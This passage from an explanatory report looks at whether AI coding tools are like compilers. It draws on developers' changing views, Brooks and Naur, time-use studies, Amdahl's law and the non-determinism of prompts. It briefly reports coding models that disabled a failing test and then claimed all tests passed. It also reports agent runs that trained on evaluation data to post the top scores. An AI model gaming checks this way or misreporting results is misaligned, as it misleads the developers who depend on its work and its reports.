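Both changed their minds about how good the tools were, Hotz several times. He had once called OpenAI's o1-preview the first model capable of programming at all, but by May 2026 he was a sceptic. According to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"*, Hotz spent six months trying models and tools, partly on tinygrad, and found that they produced quick prototypes but got fine details wrong. He thought the flaws were also getting harder to detect, because as models get better at imitating programming, their mistakes look more like good code. He mentioned models that disabled a failing test and then reported that every test had passed. He expected large organisations to suffer most, since their weaker developers could not spot the bad output.

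The same article describes Karpathy moving in the other direction. He said in autumn 2025 that agents didn't work, changed his mind after trying that winter's models, and by May 2026 put the possible gain at far more than tenfold. He still read the code, and found it bloated and full of copying, with brittle abstractions. He said "it works, but it's just really gross". An OpenAI developer who goes by "roon" expected people to stop reviewing code by hand soon, accepting that some mistakes would bring down whole systems before somebody fixed them. Roon's standard is whether the failures are tolerable, which is different from the standard programmers apply to compilers.

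In *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (July 2026), Hotz admitted that he may have been too harsh in saying that models can't program: "What's really happening is that programming is changing." He asked again whether compilers can program, and was happy with modest descriptions of the models, such as a better search engine or a "smart compiler". He thought both of Torvalds's multipliers were extreme, but was now confident that he was getting some boost himself. He warned that the tools can be tiring, and wondered where all the new software was if productivity had risen so much.

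Then, on 30 November, Hotz published *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's newest model often produced a better solution to a small block of code than he would have. On one course assignment it was the only model to pass every hidden test, with code a third as long as that of three rivals. A Google model beat him at writing GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. He also had Claude Fable 5.2 direct other Claude models to build a web server, which performed better than anything he could have made in reasonable time. Hotz had expected progress to level off in the spring, and now called that expectation "dumb".

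Some of this is consistent with Hotz's old view. A compiler can outdo expert programmers on small stretches of code, as the first FORTRAN compiler sometimes did. Writing fast GPU kernels is the same kind of work, and Hotz remarked that the powerful kernel search he had always imagined for tinygrad turned out to be a language model. The web server fits his view less well, because one model managed others until the program met its performance targets. It is hard to argue that Hotz was "still doing the coding" there in the sense he meant in 2025.

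Torvalds's view shifted more steadily. In July he took back his tenfold figure, calling it "not scientific", and said he hoped only that AI now created more productivity than it took away (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds on AI, Junk Patches, Humans, and Godzilla*, 2026, quoting a ZDNET report). Until early that year, he said, the kernel project had received more junk from language models than useful code. Many AI-generated patches fixed the immediate problem but left the underlying kind of bug in place. He used models to prototype toy projects, but in his experience they were not yet good enough for kernel fixes. Also in July, he told a Linux mailing list, in a message Willison reproduces, that whether AI is useful was "no longer in question".

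By October, Torvalds was using AI on the kernel himself. *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* (Rudra, 2026) reports that he had written a series of eight patches, crediting Claude Code, to reduce the work the kernel does when many threads (parts of a program that run at once) read the same file. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds On Why AI Works For Him* (2026) quotes him saying that he now really likes AI, if people treat it as a tool, and that they need to be very careful with it on anything important. He called AI a tool all year, but his opinion of its usefulness rose a good deal.

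### What the comparison implies about jobs

Hotz wrote in 2025 that AI will eventually replace programming jobs the way compilers replaced programming jobs and spreadsheets replaced accounting jobs. Taken literally, the comparison is not very comforting, because compilers did end one kind of work, and almost nobody now earns a living writing machine code. Many readers will still find it reassuring, since there are far more programmers today than in 1957. Dash expects a similar loss of work for people who pride themselves on clean, elegant Python. He says there will still be a market for their skill, but "on the edges", and that accepting this will involve some grieving.

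Even if AI code generation is a compiler, and therefore only a tool, it could still threaten jobs. A person uses a tool and answers for the result, but that doesn't determine how many such people an employer needs. The tractor was also only a tool. Cherny, who told Platformer the tractor's story to show how slowly a technology can spread, noted that tractors came to outnumber horses on American farms about seventy years after the tractor's invention.

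Much cheaper computers may account for the growth in the number of programmers, which also weakens the optimistic inference that compilers caused it by making programming cheaper. Cherny nonetheless bases an optimistic forecast on a similar history. In his account, programming moved from the punched cards his grandfather used in the Soviet Union to assembly, then to languages such as Python, and now "you talk to the agent". He predicts a hundred times as many engineers as today, counting everyone who writes code or has agents write it.

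The forecast depends heavily on that definition. A hundred times the number of software developers and testers in the United States in 2023 would be about 190 million, more than the country's whole labour force. The forecast can come true there only if nearly everyone counts, including people who occasionally build a small program as part of another job. Cherny seems to mean this, since he described a manager, a designer and a product manager on his own team who all write code now. He told Platformer that many companies will need fewer engineers to do the same work, while others will hire more because each engineer can do more. He also expects the title "software engineer" to start giving way to "builder", and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the change will be "painful for a lot of people". A world with a hundred times as many builders could have more or fewer people who make a living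 from software.

Layoffs so far are an unreliable guide to AI's effect on software work. Dash (2026) argued that many companies use AI as a pretext for cuts their owners already wanted. He also suggested that many programmers like the tools better than artists do because models take over the drudgery in programming, while in creative work they take over the most human part and leave people the drudgery.

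The compiler is also a poor guide to jobs, for optimists and pessimists alike, because its share of the work is fixed. It starts from source code in a defined language, and no FORTRAN compiler ever moved on to deciding what the program should calculate. Programmers kept the rest of the work, and there was more of it as coding got cheaper. Language models have no such fixed share. Marcondes and colleagues wanted their model to help write the specification, Dash assumes that people will draft specifications with a model's help, and Cherny expects programmers soon to talk to an agent that directs other agents, which is roughly how Hotz built his server. If models can do the work that compilers left to people, the growth in programming jobs after 1957 is weak evidence of what will happen next.

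## The case that writing code was never the main cost

Many programmers believe that the work compilers left to people has long been most of the cost of software. They can accept everything Cherny and Hotz have reported about how well models write code and still expect software to become only somewhat cheaper. Two essays from the mid-1980s contain the strongest versions of the argument, and researchers have since measured some of the quantities it depends on.

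### Essential and accidental difficulties

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) borrowed Aristotle's distinction between essence and accident. The essence of a program is a structure of interlocking concepts: its data, the relationships among them, and the algorithms that work on them. That structure is the same in COBOL, Python or machine code. The accidents are the difficulties of expressing it, such as a language's awkward rules or a computer's small memory. Brooks believed the hard part was specifying, designing and testing the conceptual structure. Programmers still made syntax errors, but he called these "fuzz" compared with conceptual errors.

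The essential work on the shop's password-reset page includes deciding that known and unknown email addresses get the same answer after the same delay. Whoever builds the page has to think of that rule or learn it from OWASP, whatever the programming language. Looking up the name of the function that sends an email is accidental work.

Brooks gave four reasons to expect the essence of software work to stay hard. Software is complex because programmers merge similar parts into one, so a bigger program has more different parts rather than more copies of the same ones. It has to conform to arbitrary rules that other people set, such as an email provider's. People keep wanting to change it, since successful software attracts new uses and outlives the machines it first ran on. Finally, nobody can draw software the way an architect draws a floor plan.

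High-level languages had already removed one large source of accidental work, dealing with the details of the machine. Time-sharing removed another by letting programmers get results at once instead of waiting for a batch of jobs to run. But each kind of accidental work can be removed only once, and Brooks thought that less remained in 1986. He concluded that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

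If a project takes 100 days and 70 of them go on accidental work, removing all of that work leaves 30 days, which slightly more than triples productivity. A tenfold gain would require 90 of the 100 days to be accidental work. Brooks doubted that the share was anywhere near that high, but he offered no measurement, only his belief that the conceptual parts were by then taking most of the time.

Brooks's claim is also narrower than its reputation suggests. He argued that no single development would by itself bring a tenfold improvement within ten years, but he thought a disciplined effort on many fronts should. Expecting AI to halve the cost of software is consistent with his claim.

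Brooks considered AI, but could not see how speech recognition would change programming much, because the hard thing is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He noted that automatic programming worked in fields such as sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem and experts have explicit rules for choosing a method, but he found it hard to imagine extending it to ordinary software. He was wrong about that, since language models now write ordinary software from a description.

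Brooks's point about deciding what to say still holds, but it is now harder to apply. The code an agent writes for the reset page has to contain an expiry time for the link, so the agent decides part of the specification even if nobody asked it to. A follower of Brooks can answer that somebody still has to notice that choice and judge it.

### The team's understanding as the product

A very good specification might, in principle, hold Brooks's structure of concepts, but the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that any document could hold the most important part of what programmers produce. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that they mainly produce a "theory" of how the program handles some part of the world, and that the program's text is secondary. In this sense, which Naur took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, people who have a theory can do a thing well and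 also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can relate each part of the text to something in the world, give a reason for it, and see which existing feature a requested change resembles.

Naur's main example is a compiler written by group A, which group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated source code, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed patches that ignored features the documents discussed at length and that would have wrecked the compiler's structure. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still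 visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

In Naur's other case, a producer sold a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who had followed it since its design found faults using little more than the annotated code and what they already knew, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had full documentation and guidance but regularly ran into problems that the first group solved easily.

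Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if computers still run it. He called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the team's theory of the program from documents alone, and advised a new team to discard the text and solve the problem afresh. He also explained that people expect changes to be cheap because a program is text, text is easy to edit, and they assume editing is the main cost. If he is right, a tool that makes program text nearly free to produce does not reduce the main cost.

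Naur based his conclusion on a few cases from his own experience and that of people he knew, and he limited it to certain kinds of large programs. His claim that no document can hold the theory depends on a further argument, that people recognise similarities that nobody can put into rules. Language models didn't learn from explicit rules either, so this argument doesn't show that a model could never acquire something similar. It does show what a team gives up by accepting code that none of its members understands, which also worries Ewerlöf.

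In November 2026, Willison said he had "trouble imagining" people who are not technically engaged producing software that is good for others to use as well as for themselves. Brooks had estimated the difference in effort long before. According to a web summary of his earlier book, *The Mythical Man-Month* (2021), he put the effort for a finished product that works as part of a larger system at about nine times that of the same programs written for private use. If so, someone who builds a working program in a weekend with an agent has done about a ninth of the work such a product needs. Some of the remaining work is also code, though, such as tests and the handling of unusual inputs.

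Two people who build software products made a similar case in a 2026 article for the technology publisher O'Reilly. They argued that the obstacles to shipping were always things like product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release processes, and concluded that the speed of writing code was never the limit. Their strongest evidence is a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic. Fung said that writing code, writing tests and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) rarely slow her team down any more, and that verification, code review and security now do. But her account implies that writing code did once slow the team down, so it doesn't support the claim that it was never the limit.

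### How developers spend their days

How tight Brooks's bound is depends on how much of the work is coding, and surveys of developers suggest that the share is small. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked 484 Microsoft developers how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the past week. Coding took about 11% of the week, slightly less than the 12% spent on meetings and other communication. Debugging took 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. The developers would have liked to spend 20% on coding and 15% on design. Only 8% of those invited completed the survey, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push, which may have crowded out other work.

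In a Microsoft survey conducted before the pandemic, which drew 5,971 responses, developers reported spending 17% of a typical day coding and 15% in meetings. Greg Wilson (2021), who summarised the survey in *The Daily Life of Software Developers*, was not surprised that they spent little time on development. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) compares these figures with developers' days during the pandemic. Meetings had fallen to between 8% and 10% of the day, but coding, at 18% to 20%, was not significantly higher.

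People misjudge how they spend their time, so other researchers recorded it. For *The Work Life of Developers* (2018), Meyer, Barton and colleagues logged the active window on the computers of 20 developers at four companies, every ten seconds for about 11 working days each. Coding, including reading and navigating code, took 21% of the time. Email took 14.5%, and planned and informal meetings together took about 10%. Another 12% went on remote-desktop sessions that the researchers could not classify, so coding's true share could be anywhere from 21% to 33%.

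Software.com's *Global Code Time Report* drew on similar data from more than 250,000 users of the company's tools. The median developer wrote or edited code for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a 40-hour week. The company estimated that developers spent another 41 minutes a day on other work in their editors, such as reading code.

The smallest figure comes from *Measuring Program Comprehension*, in which Xia, Bao and colleagues recorded 3,148 hours of computer work by 78 developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies. The developers spent 5% of that time editing, 24% navigating code and documents, and 58% understanding them. These percentages cover only project work at the computer, because the researchers left out meetings and idle periods. Developers spent a larger share of their time on understanding when the product had already been released than when they were still building it.

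The developers apparently spent most of their time rebuilding a theory of the program, which looks like strong support for Naur, but not all the time they spent not typing went to essential work. Xia and colleagues also examined 200 long stretches of reading to find out what had made them long. Missing or inadequate comments contributed to 46% of them, poor or missing documents to 40%, and meaningless names to 38%. In one case, the code used variables called "br1" to "br5" to read five files, and the developers kept going back to check which was which. In Brooks's terms, such difficulties are accidental, and a tool could remove them.

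Estimates of how much time developers spend coding depend more on the definition of coding than on the method of measurement. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites detailed surveys by Microsoft, IDC and Atlassian that put active coding at 11% to 16% of the week. It also cites a finding of more than 60% when "coding" includes related work such as debugging and refactoring. Autocomplete mostly helps with active coding, but interactive agents cover much of this broader work, so 11% is the wrong upper limit on the time they can save.

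### How project budgets divide

Measuring how developers spend their week leaves out the analysts, testers and managers a project also pays for. Jones (2007), in *Estimating Software Costs*, gives an example of a typical breakdown of effort for a program of roughly 10,000 COBOL statements that takes 20 staff-months. Requirements take 10% of the effort, analysis and design 20%, coding 30%, testing 35%, and installation and training 5%.

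Jones used this split to illustrate a common rule of thumb, then warned against relying on it. Coding can be about 60% of the effort in programs under 1,000 lines, but it is often less than 15% in systems over a million lines. Work that belongs to no single phase, such as quality assurance, manuals and integration, can exceed a quarter of the total, and estimators tend to forget it.

Program size may explain some of the disagreement over AI. Cherny's audience of founders worked mostly on young, small programs, where coding is a large share of the effort and faster coding saves a lot. On a very large system, the same tool can write code just as fast and barely reduce the total effort.

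There is little public data behind such percentages. *Huge effort data-set for project phases* (Shape of Code, 2017) reports that most research papers on the subject reuse earlier figures, and the few with new ones often cover half a dozen projects. The post uses percentages for 2,570 projects, supplied by two Chinese researchers, about ten times as many projects as in all the public data combined. These projects were small, ranging from one person working for a few months to perhaps ten people working for over a year. The post tests several standard statistical distributions and finds none that fits every phase well. It also notes that safety-critical projects tend to spend heavily on requirements and testing, while companies in fast-moving markets put more into coding and deployment.

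Yang, He and colleagues studied 75 industry projects, also from China. The shares of effort spent on coding and testing varied with the size of the program and the team. The shares for requirements and design differed considerably from the recommended shares in COCOMO, a standard cost model.

Budgets like these don't include work after delivery. Software engineers commonly believe that maintenance costs more than all the work before it. *Framework for Measuring Program Comprehension* (Siegmund, 2012), for example, calls maintenance the main cost factor, though the thesis starts from this claim and doesn't measure it. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't establish how much of the total cost is coding, because maintenance also involves writing, changing and testing code.

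### Where "25 to 35 percent" comes from

In arguments about AI, people often say that coding is only 25 to 35 percent of the work. The figure comes from the consultancy Bain's annual *Technology Report* (2025), and it is the share of time "from initial idea to product launch" that goes to writing *and testing* code. That period excludes maintenance after launch, and Bain's wording doesn't make clear whether it includes weeks when an idea is waiting for approval. If it does, the figure is a better guide to how much sooner a product could launch than to how much cheaper it could be, since a waiting idea takes little labour.

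The only evidence Bain gives is a note under a chart, which refers to surveys of developer teams of about 2,000 to 20,000 people at companies that sell software as an online service. Bain doesn't give the number of respondents or describe the questions. Teams that large probably build large systems, where Jones would expect coding's share to be low, so the figure may not apply to small companies.

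A year earlier, Bain's *Beyond Code Generation* (2024) gave a quite different number. It reported that developers spend "about half their time writing and testing code", so a 30% saving on that half gives 15% overall. Both figures could be right, because developers' time is only part of the time between an idea and a launch. But if writing and testing code took no time at all, output could double under the 2024 share and reach only 1.3 to 1.5 times its current level under the 2025 share.

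People drop the number's qualifications as they repeat it. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, a widely sourced essay updated in October 2026, gives it as a share of the "total software development lifecycle". The essay says doubling coding speed would therefore improve the whole by 15% to 25%, though the arithmetic gives 14% to 21%. It does warn that the evidence doesn't support a universal ceiling on what AI can add.

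Bain's figure is only a plausible estimate by a firm with experience of large software companies, and it suits a consultancy that sells advice on reorganising the whole process. Wright (2026), in *AI coding runs into real-world limits*, quotes Bain's later warning that optimising a single activity "simply shifts bottlenecks elsewhere". Bain's figure is close to the 30% in Jones's example only because the two are defined differently. Jones's 30% is for coding alone, and coding and testing together take 65% of that budget, about twice Bain's share.

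### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out in the 1960s how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. Call the original time 1, let *p* be coding's share of it, and let *s* be the factor by which coding speeds up. The rest of the work still takes 1 − *p*, and coding now takes *p*/*s*. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

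Suppose coding takes 12 hours of a 40-hour week, so *p* is 0.3. If the tools double the speed of coding, it takes 6 hours, the week's work takes 34, and the overall gain is 40/34, or 1.18. A tenfold speed-up cuts coding to 1.2 hours and raises the gain to 1.37. If code became instant, the other 28 hours would remain and the gain would be 1.43.

| Coding's share of the work | Coding 2× faster | Coding 10× faster | Coding instant |
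|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (upper end for Jones's very large systems) | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 30% (Jones's typical budget) | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% (Jones's small programs) | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% (Brooks's threshold) | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

If writing code takes 12 of every 40 hours of software work, or 30%, doubling coding speed saves 6 hours. Going from coding ten times faster to coding instantly saves little more than one hour. Someone who holds this view can therefore reasonably expect little further change in total hours, even if models improve enormously at writing code. Still, saving all 12 hours would cut the labour cost of software by 30%, which is a very large sum for the industry.

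Early compilers worked on a bigger share of the cost, half to three quarters by Backus's estimate, so IBM's fourfold saving on that share gives an overall gain of 1.6 to 2.3 times. Brooks would say that compilers made such large gains by removing difficulties that tools can remove, which left fewer for later tools.

A review of the study by Demirer and colleagues on the blog Muratbuffalo uses the formula in reverse, estimating *p* from the measured gains. Autonomous agents and the earlier tools together were associated with 2.8 times as many commits but only 1.3 times as many releases, which implies a *p* of about 36%. The figure is 35% for autocomplete and 32% for interactive agents. The blog's author infers from this stable value that the overall gain is capped at about 1.5 times, and finds the value close to what developers say about their own weeks.

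The agreement is suggestive, but weaker evidence than an independent measurement. The calculation treats the increase in commits as the speed-up in coding, but developers can split the same work into more commits. Demirer and colleagues used a more flexible model, in which code and human effort can partly replace each other.

### What cheap code does to the other costs

Amdahl's law assumes that the work that isn't sped up stays the same size. In software, some of that work exists because code has been expensive to write. Teams write detailed specifications and hold long design reviews partly because building the wrong thing wastes months. If a wrong attempt wastes only an afternoon, they can test an idea by building it.

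Brooks himself gave the best argument for this. He thought the hardest part of building software was deciding precisely what to build, and that clients cannot do this completely until they have tried some versions of the product. He therefore recommended rapid prototyping, the quick building of rough working versions, to address the essential difficulties of software and not just the accidental ones. Prototypes are made of code, so cheaper code makes the requirements stage cheaper too. The manager at the online shop could click through three versions of the reset page on the day of the request and choose one.

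Brooks also explained why this has limits. A prototype usually covers the main path and ignores exceptions and invalid inputs. The manager's three versions would settle the wording and the number of steps, but not whether an attacker can forge the shop's web address in the link. The O'Reilly article makes a related complaint about work that people do only because AI made it easy, which was 27% of AI-assisted work in an Anthropic study of its own engineers. Some of this work is prototypes that inform real decisions. The rest, the article argues, is work that nobody had thought important enough to do before, and colleagues still have to review it.

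Cheaper code also makes mistakes cheaper to fix. In 2001, Barry Boehm and Victor Basili estimated that projects spent about 40% to 50% of their effort on avoidable rework, and that fixing a problem after delivery often cost 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design (both figures are listed in the University of Washington's *Bohem/Basili rules of thumb*). Sceptics about AI can cite the factor of 100 to argue that careful thought beforehand saves the most money. Optimists can reply that rework is partly recoding and retesting, so agents could reduce it, though how much depends on why late fixes are so expensive. An agent can quickly rewrite a reset page that stores its codes in the wrong place, but it can't as easily undo a leak of customers' accounts.

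Naur advised new teams to discard a program they didn't understand and write their own, which he expected to cost no more than reviving the old one. If agents do most of the rewriting, it costs much less. But Naur recommended a fresh start because the new programmers would build their own theory of the program while solving the problem. A team that has an agent write the replacement may understand it no better than the old program.

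Testing is the largest item in Jones's example budget, at 35%, and agents write tests. If they speed up testing as much as coding, *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.65. A tenfold speed-up of that work then gives an overall speed-up of 2.4 times instead of 1.37, and the ceiling rises to 2.9. Fung's remark that writing tests rarely slows her team down suggests that some of this is already happening.

Brooks, however, considered testing accidental work when it checks that the code faithfully expresses the design, and essential work when it checks the design itself. An agent that misreads the request for the reset page can write tests based on the same misreading, and the code will pass them. For this reason, the O'Reilly article recommends that people write the tests for AI-generated code for now, particularly for unusual cases. It says that a developer who can't write the test probably doesn't understand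 the code well enough to release it.

The other work can also grow. If reviewers read every line, tripling the amount of code triples their work, and the 28 hours in the example would increase. On Fung's team, checking became the constraint once code was plentiful. Amdahl's formula assumes the remaining work stays constant, so teams can exceed its limit if that work shrinks and will fall short of it if the work grows.

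Let *t* be the speed-up of everything other than coding, with a value below 1 if that work slows down. The overall gain becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*t* + *p*/*s*). Suppose again that coding is 30% of the work and becomes instant. To double output, the other 28 hours of a 40-hour week have to shrink to 20. Prototypes that replace some meetings, less rework, and tests written by agents could plausibly save that much, provided that extra review doesn't use up the time saved. For a tenfold gain, the 28 hours have to shrink to 4. Fast code generation alone can't do that, because people would have to stop doing most of the requirements, design and checking, and the only obvious way is for AI to do that work as well.

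A company could test this on itself. If coding took 30% of its effort before AI, and it now finishes more than 1.43 times as much software per person at the same quality, then the rest of the work must also take less effort per unit of software. The company would need to count finished software rather than commits, and to know how its effort was divided before the tools arrived. Few companies seem to have kept a record of that.

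## Whether a prompt can serve as source code

Teams that keep source code must understand, fix and clean it up for as long as the program is in use. A team that kept only the prompt and had a model rewrite the code after every change could avoid much of that work. C programmers already avoid it for machine code, and the reasons they can do so help show whether a prompt can serve as source code.

### Why programmers can ignore compiled code

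C programmers can rely on the language's definition, which every compiler has to follow, and everybody agrees that any departure from it is the compiler's fault. If `a` is 40 and the compiled program gives 43 for `a + 2`, the compiler has a bug that its makers should fix, and the programmer has no reason to try rewording the sum.

Compilers mistranslate programs more often than most programmers notice. In 2011 John Regehr's group at the University of Utah published the results of three years of testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. They had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes turned a valid program into wrong machine code without any warning. CompCert did best. Its developers had a computer-checked proof that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning, and after they fixed some of the unproved parts, about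 six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrong code.

The Utah group could find these bugs because C has a definition. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, a method called differential testing. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains that if several implementations of one specification produce different outputs from the same input, at least one of them has a bug.

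C's definition leaves compilers some freedom, for instance in how they round floating-point numbers. *LLM4FP* (2025) describes a system that generates programs that give different floating-point results under different compilers or optimisation settings. Programmers who need identical results everywhere know to take precautions there, but nobody has listed the places where English leaves similar freedom.

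### Non-determinism

Martin Fowler, a software designer and author at the consultancy Thoughtworks, thinks language models may change programming as much as the move from assembly to high-level languages did, but in a different way. In a passage quoted in the blog post *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, he recalls that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get "the exact same bugs". He can't store a prompt and expect it to behave the same way each time. Programmers are therefore moving up a level of abstraction and, in a phrase he credits to his colleague Birgitta Böckeler, "moving sideways into non-determinism at the same time".

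Böckeler (2025), in *I still care about the code*, argues that language models are "inferrers", not compilers, because a compiler turns structured input into repeatable output. She suspects that anyone who constrained a model tightly enough to make it predictable would no longer be giving it ordinary language, and might lose what makes the model valuable. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* (2024) makes the related argument that a business can't maintain, debug or extend software that might behave differently after the next compilation.

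Böckeler weighs how much damage a failure would do, how likely it is, and how likely the team is to catch it, rather than concluding that people must read every line. To make this concrete, she asks developers when they would be happy to release a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines if they were on call that night.

A team can stop the variation by committing the generated code, as the post about Fowler points out. But then the code is their source, and the prompt is only how they got it.

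Variation in the code can also be harmless, as it is when two versions of a C compiler produce different code from the same source. According to *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), programs with different structures can meet the same requirement and behave alike, so asking whether two runs produce identical output is the wrong place to start. The behaviour only has to stay within agreed limits. The definition of C sets those limits for a compiler, but the writer of a prompt has to set them some other way.

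### Underspecification

Even a model that always returned a correct program would have to choose among the many programs that satisfy a short English request.

In an experiment, Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, asked programmers for a function that suggests meeting times. It takes a day's calendar and the length of the meeting, and returns start times that respect typical working hours and don't conflict with existing events. Imagine a day from 9:00 to 17:00 with meetings from 9:00 to 10:00 and from 11:00 to 17:00, and a user who wants an hour. One reasonable program might accept a slot if, for every existing meeting,

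`start >= busy_end or end <= busy_start`

and another if

`start > busy_end or end < busy_start`

With `>=` and `<=`, the program allows back-to-back meetings and offers 10:00. With `>` and `<`, it requires a gap between meetings, so it returns an empty list and the user concludes that the day is full. Some offices would want the gap so that people have time to change rooms. The request doesn't specify which rule to use, and a program's author may choose one without noticing.

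The 72 participants used the free version of ChatGPT-4o for this task or one about allocating resources. A third could start prompting at once. Another third first filled in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs and some acceptance criteria. The rest also had to write down edge cases, tie-breaking rules, things the function must never do and properties that must always hold. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. Compared with no specification, the short template reduced failures by 8.7% and the long one by 47.2%. Participants who hadn't written down such requirements overestimated how correct their programs were by about 23 percentage points.

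ChatGPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably guess better. But Onagh and Nayebi based some of the hidden tests on rules they considered plausible but never told the participants, so a model that followed the request perfectly could still have failed those tests.

George Hotz raised three objections to English as a programming language in a 2025 post calling AI a compiler. He thinks English works for common programs only because they are common, and that anyone writing something new must be as wordy as in an ordinary programming language. He also points out that makers of different compiler versions all promise to follow the language's definition, but English has no such definition. Finally, he says that changing one part of a prompt can affect the entire output.

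Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, illustrates the last problem. Mehta had agents build the same application, a shared board on which a team drags cards between columns, 90 times from one detailed specification. With Claude Opus 4.7 at a high reasoning setting, all six programs worked at the first attempt. Mehta then added a paragraph that asked for an attractive design without mentioning functionality, and only one of the next six worked. Three failed to deploy properly and two had trouble moving cards. In a similar run, the agent traced a broken drag to a decorative blur it had added. Six runs are few, and Mehta ran the second batch some weeks after the first. Still, a C programmer who changes a colour can expect the compiler to preserve the meaning of every function that nobody touched.

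The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the general argument against English in the late 1970s, in a note called "On the foolishness of 'natural language programming'". Programmers still cite it, including one in the forum thread *LLMs Bring New Nature of Abstraction* about Fowler's remarks. Dijkstra thought the few simple rules of formal notation protect people by excluding a lot of nonsense that is very hard to avoid in ordinary language, though many people see the notation as a burden that computers impose on them. In the meeting function, having to type either `>` or `>=` gives a programmer a chance to notice a choice that is easy to miss when writing "should not conflict with existing events".

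More careful English helps. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) discusses a request for photo uploads that leaves the model to decide on permissions, size limits, storage and compression. Four sentences settle most of this: users can upload JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 MB, the photos go to a named storage service, only the uploader can delete them, and the program shrinks them to at most 1,024 pixels. These sentences still don't settle who can see the photos, or what happens when somebody chooses an 11 MB file. The writer can add more sentences, but has no way of knowing when there are enough.

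### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Vivek Haldar defends his 2023 description of language models as compilers against the objection about non-determinism. He had meant that models let people express their intent at a higher level, not that they share every trait of a compiler. He also argues that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Programmers already cope with not knowing when a garbage collector (which frees unused memory) will run, in what order threads will take turns, or whether a piece of data will be in the processor's cache. Haldar thinks they can cope with models too, by writing clear specifications, running the generated code and checking it against the intended outcome.

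His examples are weaker than they look. A garbage collector's timing varies, but it must never free memory that the program can still reach. A cache may be slow or fast, but it must return the right data. In both cases somebody has written down exactly what may vary, so any other variation is a bug. The meeting function has no such rule about gaps. People can check a program against the intended outcome only as far as somebody has worked out what they intend.

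Repeated attempts are useful where people do supply a check. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts whether flights will leave late. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times with fixed settings. The scores of identical runs typically differed more than the pairings' average scores did. Keeping the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program than making one, provided that the team first rejected programs that broke the task's rules on data. Only 10 of the 312 runs broke those rules, for example by training on data meant for evaluation, but they produced the seven highest scores.

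Another way to use several attempts is to generate several programs and take the majority answer. This helps only if the programs make different mistakes. If three programs are each wrong on 10% of inputs and their errors are unrelated, at least two are wrong on 2.8% of inputs. If they are all wrong on the same 10%, voting doesn't reduce errors. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) notes that the usual evaluations of generated code don't directly address how often programs fail on the same cases. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), shared failures often appear only on unusual inputs that ordinary tests don't cover.

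Disagreement among the programs can be more useful than a vote. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a tool that generates many programs from one request, groups them by behaviour and treats wide variation as a sign that the request is ambiguous. If seven of ten meeting functions offer 10:00 and three don't, the team knows to ask the user about that time. This method misses the ambiguity if the model makes the same assumption in all ten programs.

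### What changes when people regenerate a program

*The Illusion of Safety* (2026) credits Ouyang and colleagues with the first systematic study of this, which found that ChatGPT's answers to a repeated request varied in correctness, complexity and style. Later results on correctness are more encouraging. In Mehta's experiment, seven identical runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced 10 to 17 source files and 792 to 1,319 lines of code, and the amount of styling code varied fifteenfold. Mehta scored each program on 14 features, giving 3 points if a feature worked at once, 2 if it needed a single corrective prompt and 1 if it never fully worked. All seven programs scored between 38 and 42 out of 42, and their size had no clear relationship to the score. With the newer Opus 4.7 at the higher reasoning setting, all six programs in the basic configuration scored 42.

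Engineers used to reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Mehta notes that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any value but the default, and that Google advises against lowering it for reasoning tasks on Gemini 3. Even a temperature of zero did not remove all the variation. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports two runs at that setting whose first attempts should have been identical, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a study of 60,000 agent runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which the share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

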